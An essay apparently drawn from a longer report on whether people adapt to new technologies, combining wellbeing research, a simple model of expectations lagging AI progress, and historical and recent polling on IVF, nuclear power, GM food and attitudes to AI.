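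Being laid off, by contrast, had no lasting effect once the team allowed for income and for whether people were in work. So people got over the layoff itself but did not get used to being unemployed. Satisfaction also fell before unemployment began. Men who would become unemployed within a year were already 0.27 points less satisfied, and the effect was smaller three to four years ahead.

Replication Index reports that satisfaction recovers when people find work again, and attributes most of the drop to lost income. The German panel data support the claim about recovery better than the claim about income, because Clark and colleagues held household income constant and still found a large drop. The chapter also mentions status and a sense of purpose, which may explain some of the drop that income does not.

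Its evidence on disability bears on Sterling's bored posthumans. A 2014 study found that people born with a mobility disability were more satisfied with their lives than people who acquired one later. The number of years they had lived with the disability did not matter. So Sterling may well be right about people who grow up after a singularity, even if their parents never fully get used to it.

Results also depend on the question asked. In a randomised experiment, very poor families in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay received prefabricated houses to replace shacks of cardboard and tin. Their satisfaction with their housing rose and stayed up, while their satisfaction with life in general rose and then, within about 28 months, fell back to its earlier level. Asking only about life in general would have suggested that the houses had stopped mattering to them.

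The chapter distinguishes two processes that could cause this fading. Feelings respond mostly to change, so the excitement of a new house wears off. Aspirations can also rise with what people have, so a phone that seemed excellent in 2026 may seem dated in 2028. Altman's wonders go through both, becoming first routine and then the minimum people expect. Someone whose excitement has merely worn off should be content with today's AI, but someone whose aspirations have risen will be dissatisfied with it until the next model comes out.

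### A simple model of lagging expectations

How surprised people are should depend on how fast a technology moves compared with how fast they adjust. The following model is an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data on AI. Let X be what AI can do, counted in doublings, so that adding 1 to X means twice the capability. Let E be what people expect of it, on the same scale. Suppose that expectations move towards reality at a rate proportional to the gap:

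dE/dt = a(X − E).

The constant *a* sets the speed of adaptation. If AI stopped improving, the gap would halve every (ln 2)/*a* years. We assume this half-life is two years, so *a* is about 0.35 per year.

Now let X grow steadily by g doublings a year. Writing D for the gap X − E,

dD/dt = g − aD.

The gap settles at D = g/a, whatever its starting size. If it is smaller than that, capability grows faster than people adjust, so the gap widens. If it is larger, people adjust faster and it narrows.

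METR has reported doubling times for the length of software tasks AI can complete. If that length doubles every seven months, or 1.7 times a year, expectations settle about 5 doublings behind, a gap of roughly 31-fold. If it doubles every 3.6 months, or 3.3 times a year, the gap settles at about 9.6 doublings, or roughly 780-fold.

At either pace, people's expectations lag behind AI by 1/a years, or a little under three years. This lag stays constant as long as the pace does. If surprise depends on the gap between what people expect and what AI can do, it stays constant too. Over ten years of seven-month doublings, capability would grow more than 100,000-fold without anyone becoming more surprised than at the start, so a constant level of surprise is not evidence that little is changing.

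Surprise increases only when change speeds up relative to adaptation. If the doubling time fell from seven months to 3.6 and stayed there, the gap would widen from about 5 doublings to 9.6, with half of the increase coming in the first two years, and then level off. In Good's intelligence explosion, where each doubling comes sooner than the last, the gap would keep widening. Sterling's people live after the change is over, so g = 0 and their surprise fades to nothing. Kelly's people live with a constant g, so their surprise levels off. Sterling and Kelly can therefore both be right about how life would feel, provided that the explosion doesn't happen or has already finished.

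However, a constant gap can still be wide. Life would feel ordinary to people who are always 31-fold behind only if they also got used to being surprised, and the model does not include that kind of adjustment.

The equation also assumes that people never learn the trend. Someone who expects a doubling every seven months and gets one will eventually have no gap. If the doublings then start coming every 3.6 months and she doesn't revise her forecast of the pace, she will fall about 4.7 doublings behind. Professional forecasters such as Cotra are roughly in this position. The original equation probably describes the public better, since most people don't follow such charts.

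Counting in doublings also assumes that going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks is as surprising as going from 100 hours to 200. If people responded to the number of hours instead, their surprise would grow exponentially even if the doubling time stayed constant. Or they might respond to neither measure and notice AI only when it can do their own job.

The two-year half-life is a guess, and the gap is proportional to it. With a four-year half-life, seven-month doublings would leave people almost 10 doublings behind. The weather study might suggest a half-life in that range, but it measured when people stopped posting about the cold, not what they expect a computer to do. The model also assumes that everyone is paying attention to AI. For people who ignore it, as Mowshowitz said most were doing, *a* is close to zero until something forces them to look.

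### Why AI may be different

Of the conditions in these studies, only the climate keeps changing in one direction for decades, and it changes slowly. A marriage or a road charge brings one change, and people then have years to get used to a roughly stable situation. Traffic in Stockholm remained stable after its initial fall, so residents in 2011 faced much the same charge as in 2007. Translation software may change so quickly that a translator who gets used to this year's version has to adjust again next year.

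An unusually cold week differs from other cold weeks by a few degrees, and people already know how to deal with it. An AI that takes on a new kind of work can't be compared with earlier AIs on a similar scale, and what people learned from the last one may not help them with it.

The processes Laurin studied depend on a moment when an expected change takes effect. AI as a whole has no such moment, but particular uses of it do, such as the day a company hands its help desk to a program. Her results suggest that the staff would think a little better of the program within a couple of days if they believed the decision was final. If they thought they could still reverse it, they might resist instead.

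The findings on unemployment probably apply best to AI, since people who lose work to a machine also become unemployed. But the Germans in the panel became unemployed while most people around them had jobs, and they recovered by finding work again. If AI removed jobs faster than new ones appeared, fewer people could recover that way, and five years of data on those who stayed unemployed give little reason to think that people would get used to being out of work.

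## Public opinion before and after earlier technologies arrived

If people get used to new technologies as they got used to Stockholm's road charge, polls from before and after a technology arrived should show it, but few good ones exist. Pollsters rarely ask about an invention until it is in the news, and they have often changed the question by the next survey. In vitro fertilisation is the best-known example of the public coming to accept a technology, but the evidence for that shift is weaker than people usually suppose. Nuclear power is the main example of opinion turning against a technology already in use.

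### In vitro fertilisation

Doctors perform in vitro fertilisation (IVF) by fertilising an egg in a laboratory dish and placing the embryo in the womb. The first baby conceived this way, Louise Brown, was born in England on 25 July 1978. The usual story is that people were horrified by the idea until they saw her. *Pandora's Baby*, Weber's review of Robin Marantz Henig's book of the same name, tells this story with two figures. It reports that in 1969 more than half of American adults thought IVF, artificial insemination and surrogate motherhood were "against God's will", and that in 1978 "the same poll" found that 60% thought IVF should be available to anyone who wanted it.

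The 60% almost certainly comes from a different poll than the 1969 figure. Harris conducted the 1969 survey, while the 60% matches a Gallup survey of 4–7 August 1978, whose full wording appears in the Ethics Advisory Board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979). Gallup explained in vitro fertilization and then offered two views of it. Some people opposed it as "not natural", and others favoured it because it would give a husband and wife a child they could not otherwise have. The second view appealed to 60%, the first to 27%, and 13% had no opinion. People could easily have answered Harris's question about God's will and Gallup's question about a childless married couple differently on the same day, so these figures can't show how far opinion moved in nine years.

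Harris surveyed 1,501 American women in August 1978. Only 52% said they approved of in vitro fertilization, but 85% thought it should be available to married couples who could not have children otherwise, and 21% thought it should be available to unmarried couples living together. 63% would have prohibited it until further tests had shown whether it caused birth defects. The answers varied more with the wording and circumstances in the question than public opinion did over time in most of the historical cases that people cite as changes of mind.

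The Center for Genetics and Society's *Happy Birthday Louise* disputes the claim that the public first opposed IVF and then got used to it. It describes the first reaction as "fascination and approval", and so rejects the common argument that the public will get used to cloning and designer babies as it did to IVF. The sociologist Bernard Barber's statement to the Ethics Advisory Board supports this account. He said that the ethical debate of the early 1970s had stayed within small, knowledgeable elites, and that even the *Hastings Center Report*, a leading bioethics journal, had published nothing on human IVF in its first eight years. Most Americans probably had no settled opinion to change. The only evidence of earlier hostility is the 1969 poll, which also asked about surrogacy and artificial insemination.

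The best series of surveys comes from Australia. *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* (Kovacs, Morgan and colleagues, 2003) reports 14 national surveys that asked about IVF for infertile married couples. Approval was 77% in July 1981, soon after the first Australian IVF births, fell by eight points the following year and reached 86% in 2001. Approval of letting couples donate spare embryos rose from 45% in 1982 to 65% in 1993, but disapproval stayed at 30% throughout. The undecided share fell from 25% to 5%, so the gain could have come entirely from undecided people.

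Weber takes the history as a lesson against slippery-slope arguments, which she thinks hindsight almost always refutes. But the slippery-slope argument against IVF was partly right about what people would come to accept, whether or not the change was good. In 1979, some of the Americans who opposed government funding told a board advising HEW, then the US health department, that IVF could lead to surrogate mothers and to donors from outside the marriage. Between 1993 and 2000, Australian approval of donor sperm rose from 18% to 38% for single women and from 7% to 31% for lesbian women.

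Acceptance also stopped growing for some uses of reproductive technology. In 1982, 32% approved of surrogacy when asked a question that didn't mention payment. In 1993, 30% approved of commercial surrogacy, and disapproval had risen from 44% to 59%. *High and growing disapproval of sex-selection technology in Australia* found that the share who strongly disapproved of using IVF to choose a child's sex grew from 31% in 2007 to 40% in 2016, though IVF itself was routine by then.

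In Gallup's *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos*, from May 2024, 82% called IVF morally acceptable and 10% called it wrong, while 49% called destroying frozen embryos acceptable and 43% called it wrong. In 1978, less than two weeks after Louise Brown's birth, Harris asked women whether doctors should be allowed to fertilise several eggs and discard all but one, and 45% said yes and 40% no. The questions differ, but Americans seem about as divided on the embryos now as they were then.

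### Electric light, the telephone and the Moon

Nobody polled the public about electric light or the telephone when they were new, since scientific polling began only in the 1930s. Historians rely on newspapers, trade journals and accounts of exhibitions, which record the reactions of writers and crowds but leave out most other people. Carolyn Marvin's *When Old Technologies Were New* (1988) describes the electric spectacles of the late nineteenth century and the fear that the telephone would let unsuitable strangers into respectable homes. In *American Technological Sublime* (1994), David Nye argues that awe at such displays faded with familiarity, so each new display had to outdo the last.

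Vincent Mosco argues in *The Digital Sublime* (2004) that technologies have their largest effects after they stop inspiring wonder and become banal. Electricity fits this well, since the wonder was over long before farm life began to change. Crowds marvelled at the lights of the Chicago world's fair in 1893, but in the mid-1930s about nine in ten American farms still had no electricity.

The Moon landings are the clearest case of a technological achievement that inspired wonder and was also covered by polls, though the polls mostly asked about money. In *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight* (2003), the historian Roger Launius collected these polls and found that throughout the 1960s most Americans thought Apollo was not worth its cost, except in July 1969, the month of the first landing, when 53% thought it was. In April 1970, Harris asked whether landing on the Moon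 had been worth four billion dollars a year for nine years, and 39% said yes, according to The New Atlantis.

Some of that 14-point drop may be due to the mention of cost. According to KEYT, support for a new Moon programme in a 2003 survey was 22 points lower when the question mentioned spending billions of dollars. But interest had also faded as the public grew used to flights on which nothing went wrong. When the crew of Apollo 13 broadcast from space that same April, no American network carried it live. An oxygen tank exploded minutes later, and the audience came back.

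Launius compares the programme by the time of its last landing, Apollo 17 in December 1972, to a limping marathon runner. He doubts that the public had ever been enthusiastic, which would mean that support fell only from a brief peak. KEYT reports that approval later rose from 41% in 1979 to 64% around the fiftieth anniversary, by which time an earlier generation had paid for the programme.

### Nuclear power

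American supporters of nuclear power outnumbered opponents by three to one at first and by two to one in October 1978, according to Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*. Support was already slipping before a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down on 28 March 1979. In a later poll cited in HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*, 42% said the accident had made them less inclined to support nuclear power, and the same share said it had made no difference. Only 23% wanted all plants closed.

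The larger turn against nuclear power came later. Eugene Rosa of Washington State University analyzed 26 years of polls, starting in 1975, on whether to build new nuclear plants. In IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support*, his results show opinion evenly divided after Three Mile Island and opposition growing strongly in the early 1980s. The explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, came in April 1986, too late to have started this opposition, though it may have hardened it.

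By 1999 nuclear plants supplied about a fifth of American electricity, and a generation had grown up with them. The Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Is Increasingly Ambivalent Toward Nuclear Power, Poll Says* reported that an Associated Press poll that year found 45% support, ten points lower than in 1989. The share who didn't know had doubled to one in four, while opposition had not grown. Most people thought the plants had become safer, but half still expected a serious accident. People had got used to nuclear power in the sense that they no longer thought about it much, even though fewer of them supported it.

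Opinion has since swung both ways. On a question Gallup has asked since 1994, support for nuclear energy reached a record 62% in 2010. Common Dreams (2016) reported that it was down to 51% by 2015 and 44% in 2016, when a majority was opposed for the first time. Support among Republicans fell from 68% to 53% in that single year. Overall support was back at 61% in 2025, according to Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* These swings look more like responses to events and party politics than adaptation, which should have made support level off.

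### Genetically modified food and driverless taxis

British shoppers bought genetically modified food when it first arrived, but later turned against it. From 1996, two supermarket chains sold a clearly labelled purée made from modified tomatoes, which was cheaper than the ordinary kind and sold well. In August 1998, a scientist said on television that modified potatoes had harmed rats, a claim that other scientists disputed. Shoppers had recently lived through "mad cow" disease, after years of official assurances that beef was safe, and were unwilling to accept new ones. The supermarkets withdrew the purée in 1999. The European Union approved no new modified crops between 1998 and 2004, and in 2015 it let member states ban their cultivation, which more than half of them did.

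The outcome for driverless taxis is still open. Questioning the same people before and after their first trip would be a better way to study it than comparing riders with non-riders. People who already trust the cars are likely to book first, so riders could be more favourable even if the ride didn't change their views.

Comparing a city's opinions over several years avoids that problem but introduces another, because the companies change. In October 2023 a car run by Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another vehicle had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permit, and General Motors stopped funding its taxi business in 2024. Passengers who have since grown comfortable with driverless taxis have ridden with Cruise's surviving competitors.

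### What separates acceptance from rejection

| Technology | Benefit people could see | Could people avoid it? | Accidents | Who bore the cost or risk | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IVF | A wanted baby | Yes | No early disaster | Mainly patients and their children | Gradual, over decades |
| Electric light | Obvious at once | Yes, at home | Shocks and fires | Mainly users | Decades |
| Moon landings | Spectacle and prestige | Not as taxpayers | Apollo 1 and Apollo 13 | Taxpayers and astronauts | Eight years to the first landing |
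| Nuclear power | Electricity like any other | Hardly, if living nearby | Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima | Neighbours and bill payers | Decades |
| Modified food in Europe | Little, apart from cheap purée | Only where labelled | None confirmed | Shoppers, as they saw it | A few years |
| Driverless taxis | A ride | As a passenger, but not as a pedestrian | Few, heavily reported | Other road users as well as riders | City by city |

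The technologies that did best offered a visible benefit and let people who didn't want them opt out. But the table has six cases and five possible explanations, so it can't show which explanations matter. Holding the technology constant and varying one factor is more informative.

People seem more willing to accept nuclear power when somebody else bears the risk of living near the reactor. Gallup (2026) found that 45% of Americans favoured building a plant in their own area and 53% opposed it, whereas 61% had favoured nuclear energy in general the year before. Approval of IVF varied with the benefit it offered, and was very high for helping infertile couples but low for letting parents choose a boy or a girl.

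Television helped make the benefit of IVF visible. *Looking into the Test Tube* (Dow, 2019) examines a British documentary about Louise Brown, broadcast when she was six weeks old, whose producer wanted viewers to sympathise with infertile couples. Nuclear power has no equivalent, because people can't tell which power station their electricity came from.

Accidents affect public opinion less than one might expect. Europeans rejected genetically modified food without a confirmed accident, and supporters of nuclear power still outnumbered opponents after Three Mile Island. Launius found that Americans continued to call the Space Shuttle a good investment after the *Challenger* explosion killed seven people in January 1986, perhaps partly because the people at risk had volunteered.

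All of these technologies spread over years or decades, so they are poor evidence about one that changes every few months. They do count against the claim that people always come to accept a new technology. Novelty does seem to wear off in general, as it did for both nuclear power and electric light.

### Changed minds and new generations

Polls usually question different people each time, so approval can rise without anybody changing their mind. Older people die and younger ones, with different views, reach adulthood. If *r* is the share of adults replaced between two surveys, *y* the support among those who enter and *o* the support among those who leave, then replacement changes total support by

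r(y − o).

When new adults replace those who die, the change can't move opinion by more percentage points than the percentage of adults replaced. About 1.5% of American adults are new each year, or roughly 8% over five years. The Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* reports that the share favouring more nuclear plants rose from 43% in 2020 to about 60% about five years later. Replacement could account for eight of those 17 points only if every new adult were in favour and everyone who died had been opposed. Most of the rise must therefore come from people who changed their answer.

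Over longer periods, the replacement of older generations by younger ones may explain part of a change in opinion. Support for a local nuclear plant rose by 11 points between 2001 and 2026, and nearly 40% of adults in 2026 would have joined the adult population since 2001. In the 2026 survey, Gallup found support at 50% among people under 35 and 39% among those over 54. If that gap reflects differences between generations rather than the effects of age, replacement would explain about four of the 11 points.

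Generational replacement may explain about half of the rise in American support for IVF. In August 1978, 71% of Americans under 30 favoured it, against 47% of those aged 50 and over, nearly all of whom had died by 2024. If everyone had kept their opinion for life and later generations had matched the under-30s of 1978, support would have risen from 60% to about 71%. In 2024, 82% called IVF acceptable, though the comparison is rough because the two surveys asked different questions.

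Generational replacement takes a lifetime. It can make a society comfortable with something earlier generations disliked, as Sterling expected of people who grow up after a singularity, but it can do little to help a population absorb a large change in ten years.

### Worries that move on

People may also stop worrying about a technology because a newer one has taken its place. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the psychologist Amy Orben argues that this has happened with novels, radio and smartphones, among others. The paper opens with an American paediatrician who concluded in 1941 that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film.

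In Orben's account, a new technology becomes popular with the young and adults grow alarmed. Politicians, under pressure to respond, turn to scientists. Psychologists have no general theory of how technologies affect children, so they can't build on research on the last one and must start again. Their results come too slowly to guide policy, and before they can settle the matter, another technology arrives and adults start worrying about that instead.

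Radio thus became ordinary without anyone establishing whether it had harmed children. Orben's complaint is that research never gets far enough to tell which of these fears are sound, so the cycle doesn't prove that they are silly. She has since applied a similar argument to AI. In *Science*, she and J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University wrote that research on digital harms is in a "failing cycle", too slow for governments to hold technology companies to account, the University of Cambridge reported.

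### The technologies that drop out

Anyone who says that people always adapt is probably thinking of technologies that are still around, such as trains, telephones and IVF. Technologies that the public rejected are mostly gone, and few people remember them. Suppose the public accepts six of ten new technologies and drives out the other four. A generation later, an observer will see only the six and may conclude that acceptance is certain, when the true rate was 60%. This survivorship bias affects forecasts about AI whenever their only evidence is a list of past successes.

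Nuclear power avoided the bias because the plants kept running and pollsters kept asking about it. Genetically modified tomato purée did not, and few shoppers under 40 would know it was ever sold. The bias can also work the other way, since some popular technologies disappear because they cost too much.

A fair count would start from a list of technologies drawn up before anyone knew how they would turn out. In 2003 Kiefer, in *Gallup Brain*, compared the early unease about IVF with some people's feelings about human cloning at the time. Gallup has asked about cloning since 2001, and opinion has not followed the path it took on IVF. In Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* (May 2026), cloning humans was still among the practices Americans most often called wrong, and only 27% found cloning animals acceptable, the lowest figure in 25 years. People have never had cloned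 children to get used to, but cloned animals have existed since Dolly the sheep was born in 1996.

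## Public opinion on AI since ChatGPT

AI is a better test than cloning of whether people get used to an alarming technology, because hundreds of millions of people use it every week. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million by October 2025, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025). In *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), OpenAI put its total weekly users at 1.2 billion. Over the same years, Americans became more worried about AI and then stayed worried.

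### Worry since December 2022

Pew asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. It first asked in 2021, but with a different introduction about "artificial intelligence computer programs" that learn human tasks. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) shows that the wording has stayed the same since December 2022. Pew ran the December survey about two weeks after ChatGPT came out, so that survey roughly measures opinion before chatbots.

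The table gives the percentage who were more concerned than excited. The figures by age come from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

| Survey | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 (other wording) | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
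| August 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Overall concern about AI rose by 14 points in under eight months and has hardly changed since, but who is concerned has changed. Between 2023 and 2026, concern fell by 12 points among people aged 50 to 64, as would be expected if people were adapting to AI. Among people under 30, it rose by 13 points, and the share who were more excited than concerned fell from 17% to 11%. The sample for each age group is small, so a shift of two or three points means little, but these shifts are much larger.

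Young adults also hear the most about AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which compiles surveys from several pollsters, reports that 62% of people under 30 had heard "a lot" about AI in 2025, against 32% of those aged 65 and over. If familiarity were enough to remove worry, young adults should have been the first to stop worrying. They may well have stopped being amazed by chatbots while still worrying about AI, just as people in the weather study stopped remarking on the cold but still minded it.

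In Gallup's surveys with Bentley University, the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that it was back at 39% in May 2026. Among adults under 30, it rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. Self-reported knowledge of AI also grew over those two years, with 70% of Americans calling themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about it in 2026, up six points from 2024.

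Pew surveyed 5,273 adults again in October. Park (2026) reports in *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* that more of them worried that AI was moving too fast, and that young adults drove a rise in concern about its effects on the environment and schools.

The polling firm Ipsos found a similar jump outside the United States. Across the countries it surveys, the share of people who said AI products make them nervous rose from 39% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, then was 50% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. The share who saw more benefits than drawbacks also rose, from 52% in 2022 to 59% in 2025. Small differences between years may come from changes in which countries Ipsos surveyed.

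Americans worry about AI more than people in many other countries do. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* found that in 2025 a median of 34% of people across 25 countries were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with about half in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece. Whether people have taken AI in stride therefore depends a good deal on where they live.

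### Does life feel different?

Worry is only indirect evidence about whether life feels ordinary, but Ipsos has asked more directly. In 2022, 60% of respondents expected AI products to profoundly change their daily lives within three to five years. In 2025, 53% said AI products had profoundly changed their lives in the past three to five years, only slightly more than the 49% who said so in 2022, before most of them could have used a chatbot. The change people expected may have been slow to come, or they may not have noticed it. Many may also agree to the word "profoundly" without much thought.

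Quinnipiac University asked Americans in April 2025 and again in March 2026 how much AI affected their day-to-day lives (Quinnipiac University, 2026, trend tables). Both times, 21% said "a lot", while the share who said "not at all" rose from 14% to 17%, a difference that could be chance. But the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds* reports that the share using AI for research rose from 37% to more than half over the same eleven months, and that only 27% had never used AI by March 2026.

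These are the best figures so far for the view that Kelly and Altman share about how change feels. People used AI much more, but no more of them thought it was affecting their lives. They also expected more harm from it, so the lack of felt change didn't reassure them. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that a slight majority thought AI was developing faster than they had expected. More than three years after ChatGPT, people's expectations still lagged behind AI's progress, as they would if people adjusted steadily while AI kept advancing.

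The survey question closest to the idea of taking AI in stride appears in Gallup's *AI*, a report on a June 2025 poll. In that poll, 49% of respondents chose the view that AI is "just the latest in a long line of technological advancements" that people will learn to use to improve their lives, and another 49% chose the view that it is very different from earlier advances and threatens to harm humans and society. Each answer combines an opinion about how new AI is with an opinion about whether it is good, so neither fits people who think AI is unprecedented but beneficial, or ordinary but harmful. The poll therefore doesn't measure how many people find AI ordinary.

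### Why people use what they don't welcome

The number of people who use an AI tool each week doesn't show how many have accepted it. Some use it because they like it, and others because their employer bought it or because it was added to a program they already had. A student may wish that nobody in her class had a chatbot but still use one because she would fall behind her classmates if she didn't. If the whole class felt this way, they would all use chatbots without any of them having accepted the technology.

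People can also find AI useful without approving of its overall effect. An employee can report that AI saves her an hour a day and still expect a colleague to lose his job because of it. About four in ten American workers told Gallup that their organisation had adopted AI, and about two-thirds of those said it had helped their own productivity, according to Fortune (2026). About seven in ten leaders who used AI at least a few times a year said it made them more efficient, compared with just over half of the people who manage nobody.

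At any one time, people who use AI think better of it than people who don't. In a March 2026 poll by YouGov (2026), 62% of those who had seen AI used but never used it themselves expected mostly or entirely negative effects on society, compared with 47% of Americans overall. As with driverless taxis, people who like the idea of AI are likelier to try it, so this gap doesn't show that trying it improves their opinion. Surveys over time are evidence against such an effect, because opinion got worse as use spread. But perhaps using AI did improve users' opinions slightly while something else, such as news about jobs, worsened everyone's.

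Routine use is also less common than the largest figures suggest. YouGov (2026) found in February that 63% of Americans had used AI but only 23% did so regularly. Most respondents to Gallup's June 2025 poll said they would avoid embracing AI for as long as they could. Many Stockholm drivers who had opposed the city's congestion charge supported it within months of starting to pay it. Americans have had AI for much longer, but the polls show no comparable shift in its favour.

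### What the public and the experts expect

Americans increasingly expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. In Pew's surveys, the share who thought it would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026, and from 61% to 73% among adults under 30. Gallup, asking about the next ten years, found a rise from 73% to 79% in one year.

People are much calmer about their own jobs. In an Ipsos survey of 30 countries, 11% of people thought AI was very likely to replace their current job in the next five years, and 56% thought it was not likely. Both figures were the same in 2024 and 2025. Many of those countries are more optimistic about AI than the United States is, so the results are only loosely comparable with the American polls. But they suggest how someone can be gloomy about AI and still live fairly normally, if they expect the losses to fall on other people.

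AI experts are more hopeful than the public. In 2024 Pew asked the same questions of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 people who had written papers for AI conferences or spoken at them. Stanford HAI reports that 73% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, against 23% of the public. The figures were 69% and 21% for the economy, and 84% and 44% for medical care. Only 39% of experts expected fewer jobs. Because these experts work on AI, they both know more about it and have more to gain from it than most people, and the survey can't separate the two influences.

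The public generally expects slower AI progress than experts do, which suggests that its worry does not come from an exaggerated idea of what AI can do. The Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and members of the public to predict specific milestones. On questions about capabilities, the two groups agreed only 9% of the time, and where they disagreed, the public expected slower progress in 71% of cases. The median expert thought that generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, while the median member of the public said 10%. However, the public gave AI a better chance than the experts did of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2030.

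Americans on the whole expect less from AI than experts do, and they like it less. If the experts are right about the pace of progress, most people are in for considerable surprise, and we can't predict their reaction from their current attitudes.

Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive deserve little weight because they vary so much with how the question is asked. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers. It asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the previous year's survey. It asked others when every occupation would be fully automatable, and their combined forecast reached 50% only in 2116, although the two questions describe nearly the same situation.

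Few Americans seem to think machines have already caught up with people. Gallup has asked whether AI does various tasks better than people, worse, or about as well. In 2026 Americans still rated it worse than people at every task Gallup had also asked about in 2023. The share who thought it worse at driving fell by seven points, as driverless taxis spread, and the share who thought it worse at giving medical advice fell by five. Almost all of those who changed their answer moved to "about as well". The share who thought AI better than people rose only for homework, from 26% to 29%.

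### Turing's forecast about words

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing called the question of whether machines can think too meaningless to discuss. But he believed that by the end of the century, the use of words and general educated opinion would have changed so much that one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

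Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* that experts and laypeople alike now describe AI as "intelligent" or "capable of learning". But people also said in 1995 that a slow computer was "thinking", and nobody contradicted them because nobody thought they meant it. Turing's forecast is interesting only if it is about people who mean it, and then we need to know how others would reply.

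Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) come close to measuring this in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*. They showed 975 Americans a picture and a short description of 13 entities, drawn at random from a list of 26. Fourteen of the 26 were AI systems, and the rest included a rock, an ant, a chimpanzee, a corporation and an adult human. Participants rated each one from 0 to 100. Two of the questions were about what psychologists call agency, and asked how far the entity could plan and work towards goals, and how far it could control itself. Two more were about experience, meaning the capacity to feel pain and pleasure.

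Participants rated ChatGPT about the same as a rock on experience. Jennie, a robot dog, scored highest of the AI systems but still far below an ant. Participants attributed more agency than experience to the AI systems. Every system scored above the inanimate objects on agency, and Cicero, which Meta built to play the negotiation game Diplomacy, scored about the same as a chicken. Participants were even more willing to hold machines morally responsible, rating a self-driving Tesla about as responsible for harm as a chimpanzee.

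None of the questions were about whether machines think, and planning is only part of thinking. Still, a quarter of a century after Turing's date, many in this group would have contradicted someone who seriously claimed that ChatGPT has a mind like ours. An earlier survey by Anthis and colleagues, which Ladak and colleagues cite, found that 10% of Americans believed ChatGPT was sentient and 20% believed that at least some existing AI was. Anthis and colleagues defined sentience as the capacity for positive and negative experiences, which is different from thought. A machine could reason well without feeling anything, so Turing could be right about thinking even if nearly everyone agreed that machines have no feelings.

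A short video can also change opinion on this. In November 2024, Chen and colleagues had 470 people watch either no video or one of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. They then asked about 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or feeling tired. People who saw the companion video credited the models with more of these capacities than the other groups did. The machine and tool videos had no such effect, possibly because most people already thought of the models in those terms. A second experiment with 604 people, nine months later, gave the same result.

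Ladak and colleagues also describe a study in which people rated ChatGPT higher on both agency and experience after seeing its replies to three prompts. This is some evidence against the AI effect, at least as a claim about the general public, because the ratings should have fallen if people downgraded machines as they got to know them. But the effect might take years to appear, and a few minutes with a chatbot may capture only first impressions.

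### Signs of resistance

Some people have acted on their worries about AI. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI, and won a contract under which studios cannot require them to use it. Since then, much of the organised opposition has been local and aimed at the data centres that run AI. Data Center Watch, which tracks these campaigns, counted 142 activist groups in 24 states and estimated that local opposition had blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects by March 2025. According to Ipsos' *Artificial Intelligence*, Republicans are more favourable to data centres than Democrats are, but are still more likely to oppose building them than to support it.

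Like a nuclear plant, a data centre burdens its neighbours while benefiting people everywhere. Someone can use a chatbot every day and still oppose the data centre that runs it, yet she would be counted as having accepted AI if acceptance were measured by usage.

Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that in September 2026, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Among Democrats, 76% said it was too fast, compared with 54% of Republicans. When asked which party would handle AI better, 39% trusted neither. About eight in ten wanted the government to give priority to protecting workers and to keeping AI under human control. But people rated each priority separately and could call several very important, so the answers don't show where AI would rank against prices or health care when the same people vote.

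Party differences have grown clearer. In a September poll, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). If AI becomes a party issue, people may start to adopt their party's view of it, as they did with nuclear power, and polls will then be a poorer measure of how people experience the technology.

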